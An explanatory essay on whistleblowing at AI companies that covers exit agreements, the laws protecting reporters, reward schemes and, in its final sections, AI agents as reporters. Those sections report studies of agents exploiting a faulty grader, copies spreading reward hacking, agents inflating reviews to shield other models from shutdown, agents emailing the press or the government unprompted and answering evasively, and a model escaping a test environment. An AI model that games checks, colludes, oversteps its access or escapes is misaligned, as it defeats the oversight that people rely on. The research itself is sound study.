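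The companies responded differently. Anthropic published its partial policy less than five months later, and AIWI praised it as the first of these companies to commit publicly to monitoring its system. OpenAI discussed AIWI's criticisms and then released its longer policy, although it said it had started the revision before receiving them. By AIWI's count, the new version fully or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. It still offered no appeal to a reporter who disagreed with the outcome. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, but AIWI did not name the company.

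As of January 2026, no leading AI company regularly published figures on the use of its internal reporting channel, though Anthropic had shared some informally with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A low number of reports, like a low number of disclosures, could be a good or bad sign. The share of reports that led the company to change something would be more useful, especially to an engineer deciding whether to wait for an answer or go to a regulator.

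## Contracts, legal protection and rewards

An engineer whose internal report doesn't lead to action can still go to a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist. Her risk in doing so depends on the contracts she has signed and on whether the law would protect her. She could also receive a payment under some laws. In the volunteer's dilemma, restrictive contracts raise the cost of reporting, c, while legal protection and rewards lower it.

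### How much a lower cost helps

With 10 insiders and a cost of reporting half as large as its benefit (c/b = 0.5), the game gives a 54 per cent chance that somebody reports the missing test. If a law cut the cost until c/b was 0.2, the chance would be 83 per cent. Each insider's chance of reporting would rise from 7 to 16 per cent.

| Chance of at least one report | 3 insiders | 10 insiders | 300 insiders |
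|---|---|---|---|
| c/b = 0.8 | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| c/b = 0.5 | 65% | 54% | 50% |
| c/b = 0.2 | 91% | 83% | 80% |

The same reduction in what an insider stands to lose by disclosing therefore raises the chance of disclosure by a similar amount in groups of every size. Size matters much more if insiders leak independently. If protection raises each insider's chance of disclosing within a year, p, from 1 to 3 per cent, the chance that at least one does so rises from 3 to 9 per cent with 3 insiders, from 26 to 60 per cent with 30, and from 95 to more than 99.9 per cent with 300. Protection then makes the most difference in groups of a few dozen, because three people will probably stay silent even with protection, and at least one of 300 was already likely to speak.

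A right to sue for retaliation does little to encourage disclosure if insiders are unlikely to win. Suppose each of 10 insiders thinks that reporting gives her a 30 per cent chance of losing $1 million in pay and shares, so her expected cost, c, is $300,000, and that a report by anyone is worth $600,000 to her. A new law lets her sue for retaliation and recover 80 per cent of her loss if she wins. If she would win half the time, c falls to $180,000, and the chance that at least one insider reports rises from 54 to 74 per cent. If she would win only one time in ten, c falls to $276,000 and the chance rises to 58 per cent.

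### OpenAI's exit agreements

Technology companies commonly require staff to keep internal information confidential. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals nothing secret. Shares give staff more reason to keep both kinds of promise. Staff at AI companies often receive much of their pay in shares they can't freely sell, so the company may still control a large part of their wealth after they leave.

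In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and began releasing former staff from their promises.

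OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's shares, but the threat could still have kept former employees quiet. The company had no reason to carry it out against people who signed and said nothing. Because the agreement was itself secret, outsiders could also mistake a former employee's silence for satisfaction with how the company handled safety.

Agreements like these matter most for people who have left, because they would otherwise be freer to speak. In the earlier example, a crew of 5 that replaces one member each year has a 30 per cent chance of a disclosure over five years at p = 1 per cent. If an exit agreement silenced everyone who left, the chance would fall to 22 per cent, the same as for a crew that never changed. In a fast-growing industry where people often change jobs, the difference could be much larger.

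### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal conduct, but that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

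The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding shares or other earned benefits.
- They would let staff report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- They would allow staff to discuss risks in public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

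The last principle is the most demanding for a company because it lets the employee judge when the other routes have failed. OpenAI's policy allows reports to outside authorities but not leaks to the media. An engineer who reported the missing test to a regulator and saw no action would therefore lose the company's protection if she then went to a newspaper.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

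A similar dispute reached Google DeepMind two years later. On 3 November 2026 The Washington Post reported that researchers in Britain were protesting against a contract clause that barred them for life from criticising the company. The newspaper had reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, the clause became known on 21 October, when Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had also just left over military work, posted the wording from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for legally protected whistleblowing, and that he had formally complained about this in September without result.

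After Liguori's interview, current staff checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. The publicity may have made some staff more cautious at first by reminding them of a clause they had forgotten, but it also showed them that dozens of colleagues objected.

Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It has also removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new hires, though they still can't criticise the company while they work there. It has not changed existing contracts, and staff told the Post that they wanted the clause removed from those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Their request is reasonable, because someone deciding whether to speak in 2036 would have to rely on an executive's assurance that may not bind later executives.

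British law already limits the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or one of a few other failures. A report to a regulator about the missing test would probably qualify. A former employee who said that Google should not sell AI to armed forces might not be protected, because that is an opinion about company policy.

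The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes the clause as a non-disclosure agreement that keeps staff from sharing what they know about AI's dangers. A non-disclosure agreement is legally different from a ban on criticism, but someone who reveals a safety shortcut can hardly avoid making the company look bad, so a ban on criticism can also deter disclosures of fact, even if no court would enforce it. One of the employees thought an unenforceable clause could only be meant to intimidate. A company might also have copied it from an old template, but the effect on a worried engineer who can't afford a lawyer is the same.

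### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A law against retaliation helps only if an employee can show why her employer punished her. Managers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for reporting. They can point to a poor review or a reorganisation, and the company holds most of the records that would show the real reason. When OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch, it gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove what happened in such a case, and that the remaining staff learn from this.

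Legislators can respond by changing who must prove what. Under SB 53, an employee covered by the special protections must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to act against her. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If a judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway, she should win, because 60 per cent is well short of clear and convincing. She would lose under an ordinary test of which account is more likely.

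Anonymity complicates a retaliation claim. A company can't retaliate against someone it doesn't suspect of reporting, so an employee who hid her identity must first show that her managers guessed it. That might be easy with 3 insiders, but with 300 she could lose her job in an ordinary round of layoffs and never know whether her report played a part.

### Who the laws protect

California, New York and the European Union have laws that could protect someone who reports the missing test, and the US Congress is considering another. They differ most in which staff they cover and what those staff may report.

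| | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53's special protections | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Court orders and attorney's fees |
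| New York: section 740 of the Labor Law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current, former and prospective staff, contractors, shareholders and volunteers | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | The company or an authority, and in some cases the public | Each country sets its own |
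| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security around advanced AI | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, the developer's activities must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has to have died already, but a danger that could kill 20 people doesn't count. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, separately protects reports that the developer has violated the act. Sayidali and colleagues' statement that the act protects safety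 disclosures only above the threshold is therefore true only of dangers that break no rule. A large laboratory that breaks its own published framework violates the act, so an engineer who reports that it skipped a test required by the framework doesn't have to show that the model could hurt anyone.

Her job also affects her protection. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a violation of the act, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. LawAI finds the definition of a covered employee ambiguous. Someone who runs dangerous-capability tests almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who maintains monitoring software may also qualify, because the critical safety incidents defined in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get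 around monitoring. A release manager who notices a gap in the schedule probably does not qualify. The act protects only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, which would leave out most of the DeepMind staff in London.

Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. A contractor who wrongly believed that the act covered her might report without knowing what she was risking. People also stay silent when they wrongly believe they are unprotected. California's annual notice should reduce that second mistake, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises that employees must acknowledge receiving it. But the notice goes to all staff while the strongest rights belong to a few,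 so it needs to explain who has which rights.

New York's law is broader in that, since 2022, section 740 has protected people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, whether or not the danger is illegal. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence or thinks the danger is serious and imminent.

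The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, so skipping a test could be a breach. The directive also counts acts that defeat the purpose of the rules as breaches, which could help an engineer whose laboratory cut a two-week test to two days and claimed that the wording allowed it. If she shows that she reported the breach and then suffered harm at work, her employer has to prove that the harm was not retaliation.

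The directive is the only law in the table that protects people who go to the press. It protects them if they have told an authority that then took no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if they have good reason to think the public faces imminent danger. This may be of little use to an engineer in California, since a European court can't easily make an American employer rehire her.

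### Dangers that no law forbids

Most American whistleblower laws for private-sector employees protect reports of illegal conduct. This works well for fraud, which is nearly always illegal, but less well for AI, because legislators have not yet written rules for many of the dangers. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had noticed beforehand that the test environment was weak and had warned the government, it isn't clear that any federal law would have protected her, because the weakness may not have been illegal.

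She would also have had to work out which law applied before deciding whether it was safe to speak. Engineers are rarely qualified to do this, and asking the company's lawyers would reveal her concern. Uncertainty about the law therefore adds to c even for people who turn out to be protected.

The usual remedy is to also protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. Federal law has used these words for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. But a standard based only on danger might not protect the engineer. Since nobody ran the test that was supposed to show whether the model was dangerous, she may have only a broken promise to report. Staff need both protections, because SB 53 protects her by making the broken promise illegal, while a danger standard protects a colleague who finds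 a frightening ability that no promise mentioned.

Even in California, an engineer may report a weak test and then find that the laboratory's framework was too vague to forbid it. She must then show that she reasonably suspected a violation or, if she is a covered employee, a catastrophic danger.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. The bill would prevent contracts from waiving its protections and employers from forcing employees into private arbitration before they seek relief.

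Under the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. The bill's burden of proof comes from an aviation safety law, which uses the same "contributing factor" test as SB 53. The bill's double back pay could be generous for someone who lives on a salary, but compensation for someone whose loss is mostly in shares would depend more on whether a court counted the shares as damages.

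The bill's wording on dangers is slightly narrower than its supporters suggest. It protects people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, but not people who report only the danger. An engineer who went to a regulator the day she found a dangerous ability, before her managers had decided what to do, might have to argue that she already had reason to expect a poor response. She would have no protection for telling a journalist at any stage.

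Support for the bill has grown, but Congress has been slow to act on it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill, which is not Grassley's own committee. In June 2026, Grassley and a Democratic colleague, Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Members often attach unrelated proposals to that bill because Congress passes it every year.

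In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill was still pending on 5 November. As of 1 December lawmakers were still arguing over what to add to the defence bill. The dispute that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* was about exports of AI chips to China. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

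Another federal proposal could weaken the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft package, the Great American AI Act, which included its own whistleblower protections but would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. If SB 53's duty to follow a published framework disappeared, breaking the framework would no longer violate state law. An engineer who reported it could then lose her protection, even if Congress left the whistleblower sections unchanged.

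Much would then depend on the replacement, the FRONTIER Act, which is the part of the package that deals with severe risks. It would require companies to write plans for managing those risks. If it also made breaking a plan illegal, Grassley's bill would protect someone who reported the missing test, because they would be reporting a violation of federal law. By November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues.

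### Evidence on protection and money

Economists have tested whether insiders act differently when disclosure harms them less or rewards them more, mostly with data on fraud. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

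The study also compared industries. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent of those elsewhere. Money is a plausible explanation. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Staff in health care can often claim these rewards because the government pays for much of American health care. But the industry differs in other ways too. Nurses and billing clerks may see fraud more directly than most bank employees do, for instance, or feel a stronger duty to the people they serve. Like most such samples, this one includes only frauds that somebody discovered.

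In a 2021 study of the False Claims Act, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that whistleblowers filed more lawsuits when they stood to gain more. The government also investigated for longer, and it joined and settled larger shares of the suits. If money had mainly attracted people with weak cases, those shares should have fallen.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos published another study the same year that is closer to the missing test because it concerned safety. They reasoned that generous unemployment benefits make retaliation less harmful by reducing what workers lose if they are fired. When American states raised their benefits, employees made more complaints about dangerous workplaces to the federal safety regulator. This supports the central claim of the lower-cost calculation, that people who would otherwise have kept quiet will report if they have less to lose. The size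 of the effect is hard to apply to a researcher with $2 million in shares, because an extra hundred dollars a week would mean almost nothing to them, while it could matter to a factory worker deciding whether to report a broken guard rail.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's reward programme, which changed less at companies where staff could already claim rewards under state laws. In a 2022 study of deterrence, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared those companies with the rest and estimated that the programme reduced accounting fraud by roughly 12 to 22 per cent. In the earlier example of 100 companies, tripling p stopped all of them from taking the shortcut. The real effect is likely to be more gradual, because companies differ in how much they gain from cheating and in how likely they think someone is to talk.

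### What a reward for safety reports could look like

None of the AI-specific laws in the table offers a reward, and the federal bill would not either. Legal 500 notes that the False Claims Act might still apply when an AI company defrauds the government. It could cover a safety shortcut if, for example, a laboratory sold a model to a federal agency after falsely certifying that it had run the promised test.

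The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, when they exceed $1 million. The same formula would work poorly for SB 53, whose maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even at 30 per cent, the engineer would receive $300,000 for reporting one missing test, about 15 per cent of what Kokotajlo risked. A legislature that wanted rewards to matter to AI researchers would have to raise the penalties or fund the rewards from another source.

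A reward can also change how insiders respond to each other. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, insiders left disclosure to each other only when they had nothing personal to gain. In the example where reporting costs the engineer $300,000, a guaranteed reward of $200,000 would reduce the net cost to $100,000, and the chance that one of 10 insiders reports would rise from 54 to 86 per cent. A reward of more than $300,000 would end the dilemma, since every insider would do better by reporting whatever the others did. If only the first insider to report received it, they would race to report, as members of a cartel do for leniency. Real rewards are much less certain, because the SEC pays only after winning a case, which can take years.

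### False reports, secrets and motives

The main worry about encouraging reports is that there will be more mistaken ones. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 laboratories with 30 relevant staff each, and 5 of the laboratories have skipped a test. If each insider at those 5 has a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a year, and each person at the other 95 has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting by mistake, the regulator can expect about 1.5 true reports and 3 false ones. If a reward triples both rates, it can expect 4.5 true reports and nearly 9 false ones. Because several true reports can concern the same laboratory, the regulator learns of about 3 shortcuts instead of 1.3. It also has three times as many reports to check, and some honest laboratories have to answer accusations.

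Whether rewards are worthwhile depends on how easily the regulator can check reports. If someone reports a missing test, the regulator can ask for the test's records, which an honest laboratory should be able to produce in a day. Rewards also go only to people whose reports succeed, so there is little to gain from inventing a story. Evidence from the False Claims Act is reassuring about invented reports, though filing a suit takes far more effort than sending a tip. The SEC has received many thousands of tips from two people in a single year, so an office that makes reporting easy will need a quick way to set bad reports aside.

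Companies also fear for their trade secrets. A laboratory's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and an employee who takes documents to support a report could take much more than she needs. American law has offered a compromise since 2016, when the Defend Trade Secrets Act gave immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Again, someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be protected.

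With AI, a careless disclosure could also endanger the public. A document that describes how a model helped to design a pathogen could be useful to a terrorist, and details of weak security could help a thief steal the model. This is a strong argument for reporting confidentially to officials who can handle such material, and against publishing everything. It is a much weaker argument against disclosing a missing test, because the employee needs to reveal only a schedule, the public promise and perhaps the message that cancelled the test. Silence can harm security too. Grassley's bill specifically protects people who report lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, on the view that insiders are likely to notice them first.

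The objection that money displaces conscience comes from psychology. People who would report out of duty may dislike being treated as informers for hire, and colleagues may doubt their motives. In 2010 the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel published an experiment in which more than 2,000 employees considered hypothetical misconduct. When people found the misconduct morally outrageous, a reward did little to encourage reporting, and a small one could make it less likely. When they were less outraged, the size of the reward mattered a great deal. British financial regulators rejected rewards in 2014, saying they had seen no evidence that payment produced more or better reports. Most of the American studies that found such evidence came later.

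Feldman and Lobel asked people what they would do, which often doesn't predict what they actually do. If their result holds, it suggests that a small reward is the worst choice for a serious safety shortcut, and that a legislature should either offer enough to cover the loss of a career or rely on legal protection alone. People may also have fewer moral objections to being paid for the harm they suffer, as with double back pay, than to being paid for information.

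Large rewards can also encourage delay, because an insider whose payment depends on the penalty may gain by waiting until the wrongdoing grows. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably. Rewarding only the first person to report would also discourage waiting when several people know. A lone insider has no rival who could report first, so getting her to report before more people use the untested model would depend on the threat of a smaller award.

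## AI agents that do the work and see the records

Contracts, laws and rewards affect how likely each insider is to speak, but AI agents could change how many insiders there are. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as email and file search. If agents take over much of a laboratory's work, fewer people will learn that a safety test was skipped. But agents read the schedules, logs and messages that show this, and some models send reports without being asked.

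### Fewer people who need to know

The argument about numbers comes from work on coups, a much larger danger than a secret safety shortcut. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that those others can refuse. AI systems that could do these people's work would weaken this check.

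A safety shortcut needs far fewer helpers than a coup, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose agents replace the monitoring department of 40 in the earlier example, and 2 people supervise them. If p is 1 per cent and the agents never report anything, the chance of a disclosure within a year falls from 33 per cent to 2 per cent.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of this work agents already do. In August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leading" means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated with staff on more than 90 per cent of the work. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

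Press reports are less clear about how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in The Next Web, gives a lower share than *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, in The Decoder. Outsiders can't easily check any of these numbers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on this kind of automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

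None of this shows that fewer people at Anthropic would know about a shortcut today. A person still supervises the work that Claude leads, and The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck, so people are reading much of what the agents produce. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. That would add people who can see the records and whose careers don't depend on Anthropic.

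The larger change may come later, if AI agents let companies employ far fewer people. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If 3 per cent of staff know about a missing test, that is 300 people in a company of 10,000 and 3 in a company of 100. If each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking within a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 95 per cent in the larger company and 3 per cent in the smaller one.

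### What agents do with the records they read

Developers have known since at least May 2025 that models might report their users. That month, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's tests. It said that when users were doing something seriously wrong and the instructions told the model to take initiative, the model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of computer systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

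*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens without such encouragement. The researchers wrote 303 fictional workplace cases that contained something to report and 27 that did not. In each case, an agent had to summarise the files and could send email. Its instructions told it to act on its values but did not mention reporting.

One case closely resembles a secret safety shortcut. A company's batteries have caught fire and burned people, and an internal memo concludes that the law requires the company to file a report, but it hasn't. In a chat log, a manager asks an AI assistant to avoid the words "fire", "hazard" and "recall". The evidence is spread across five of the eleven files, so the agent has to combine them, as colleagues would if each knew only part of a secret.

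Six of the ten models sent reports. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than 90 per cent of cases and GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, in more than 35 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two others did so in only a small share, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3 and two OpenAI models sent none. (The paper's abstract gives "at least 3–30%" for several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the detailed results support the higher figure.)

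Jeong and colleagues also ran four of the models on two smaller sets of invented scandals, WhistleBench and SnitchBench, and on an adapted collection of real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. The table shows how often each agent emailed a government body about serious harm or misconduct.

| Model | Their own cases | WhistleBench | SnitchBench | Enron emails |
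|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20% | 83% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 52% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5% | 20% | 89% | 14% |

Across these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from never contacting the government to doing so in four runs out of five, so the researchers' description of the models' behaviour as consistent fits Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Claude. Nobody can therefore give a single value of p for a model, and a rate from an invented scandal is weak evidence of what the same model would do with a laboratory's real test logs.

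Gemini 3.1 Pro also chose different recipients than people do. In the researchers' own cases of serious public harm, it emailed the press in 93 per cent of runs and someone inside the organisation in about 1 per cent. The US federal employees surveyed in 2010, by contrast, told their supervisors far more often than the press.

Instructions can change these rates greatly. When the researchers rewrote the agent's standing instructions to encourage reporting, every model except the smaller OpenAI one reported in 75 to 97 per cent of cases. Instructions also affected honesty: four models always admitted having sent a report when the user asked, but did so less than 10 per cent of the time when instructed to answer evasively. The company that deploys an agent normally writes its instructions, so it has far more control over what its agents report than over what its engineers report.

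### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

In September 2026 Google DeepMind published a study in which some AI agents reported others for cheating. According to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, the researchers had wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates. They asked 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only an automatic grader enforced the rule.

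The agents had honestly solved 37 problems in the first hour when one of them found a flaw in the grader that let agents pass off trivial statements as proofs. The grader added each accepted proof to the library, where other agents could study the trick, and some agents also shared it in private messages. Within 27 minutes, agents had used it to claim the remaining 34 problems.

Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, gives the study's count of how the agents responded:

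| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit | About 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then used it | About 5% |
| Objected or reported it | About 24% |
| Never became aware of it | About 62% |

About 24 of the roughly 38 agents that came across the exploit (63 per cent) objected to it. One found it in the library after losing a hard problem, warned other agents privately and filed formal bug reports. It then stopped work until someone restored the integrity of the system. Another confirmed the flaw, posted a warning on the public board, filed a report and left the simulation. Others asked the organisers to reopen the affected problems, and several proposed better checks.

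The agents' reports did not stop the cheating, because the agents could not remove a false proof or block a cheat, and nobody was monitoring the feedback channel in real time. The people who could have acted found out only after the problems were gone.

That 63 per cent is much higher than any estimate of p for people, but it is not a reliable guide to how often agents would report a missing test. The agents were competing, and a cheat who claimed a problem locked everyone else out of it. An honest agent therefore had something to gain by complaining, like the insiders who kept speaking up in the experiment by Choo and colleagues. The DeepMind agents also reported one another rather than the company that had deployed them. Because they could read each other's warnings, this single run is closer to one observation than to 100 independent ones.

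Agents may also protect each other. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven leading models, and Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that an agent supervising others may inflate their reviews if a bad review could lead to a shutdown. Some critics think the experiment's design produced this result, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). If the finding is correct, a laboratory that relies on agents to check other agents' safety work could be falsely reassured by both the agents doing the work and those checking it.

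### Why 300 copies may count as one

Three hundred copies of one model are an extreme case of insiders who are not independent. Unlike three hundred engineers, who have different friends, savings and consciences, the copies share the same training and often the same instructions. If one copy overlooks the missing test, the others may well overlook it too.

Suppose 2 people and 300 agents can see that a test is missing, and that p is 1 per cent for each of the people. The agents matter a great deal if they behave independently, and hardly at all if they all do the same thing:

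| Who can see that the test is missing | Chance of a disclosure within a year |
|---|---|
| 40 people | 33% |
| 2 people, and agents that never report | 2% |
| 2 people, and 300 copies with a 1% chance that all of them report | 3% |
| 2 people, and 300 agents that each have an independent 1% chance | 95% |

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found behaviour close to the third row. In 17 experiments, agents had to write code for problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade, but they could also submit honest code or report the fault. For two models, copies of the same model almost always made the same choice after seeing that the system had accepted a colleague's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated in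 96 per cent of cases after seeing one accepted cheat and in every case after seeing three.

The DeepMind agents were also copies of one model, but some cheated, some objected, and most never saw the exploit. Each had its own mathematical persona and saw different messages. Copies that read different records can therefore behave differently, so 300 of them probably count as more than one witness, though how many more is unknown.

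An overall reporting rate from tests can't show whether having more copies of an AI model makes disclosure more likely. In test cases by Jeong and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the government in 1.5 per cent of runs. If each copy that read about a missing safety test independently had that chance of reporting it, at least one of 300 copies would almost certainly do so. But if the model always reports in 1.5 per cent of situations and never in the rest, the chance of a report is 1.5 per cent however many copies read the file. Researchers could find out which pattern holds by running the same case hundreds of times.

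Copies can still influence one another. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One honest warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. An objection may therefore do more to stop a shortcut from spreading among agents if it comes before they have evidence that the system tolerates it. Vaughan described something similar among the people who launched Challenger.

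The same dependence matters to a regulator that wants corroboration. Suppose 5 of 100 laboratories have skipped a test, and a model that checks their records flags 60 per cent of real shortcuts but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest laboratories. The regulator can expect 3 true reports and nearly 5 false ones. A second copy that makes the same mistakes adds no evidence. If the regulator instead adds a different model with the same error rates but independent mistakes, and acts only when both models flag a laboratory, it can expect about 1.8 true reports and 0.2 false ones. The real improvement would be smaller, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and so share some mistakes.

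### Whether agents should report

The case for letting agents report is strongest when very few people know. If 2 people supervise the work that 40 once did, the agents may be the only other witnesses. At p = 1 per cent, the agents together would need about a 32 per cent chance of disclosing the shortcut within a year to make up for the 38 missing people. They could point to the records that prove it, and the company could not threaten their careers, although it could replace or retrain them.

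The same tests give good reasons to worry about false or needless accusations. Some of the cases by Jeong and colleagues contained no public danger, only signs of private matters such as a job search, political activity or religion. Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrote to the government about the employee's behaviour in 61 per cent of runs. In 36 per cent it reported the employer to the government for watching its staff, sometimes writing to addresses that were not on its contact list. With improved instructions, most models reported none of the 27 harmless cases and sent most other reports to suitable recipients.

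An engineer who doubts a message can ask the colleague who wrote it, but an agent may have only the files to judge from. Someone with a grudge could plant a forged memo for it to find. Jeong and colleagues showed more generally that people can manipulate an agent's reports through the material they give it.

An agent with access to all of a company's files could also disclose trade secrets or dangerous technical details along with a valid complaint. Staff may stop putting concerns in writing, as some did at General Motors, if they expect an agent to search their messages for misconduct, and human insiders would then have less proof.

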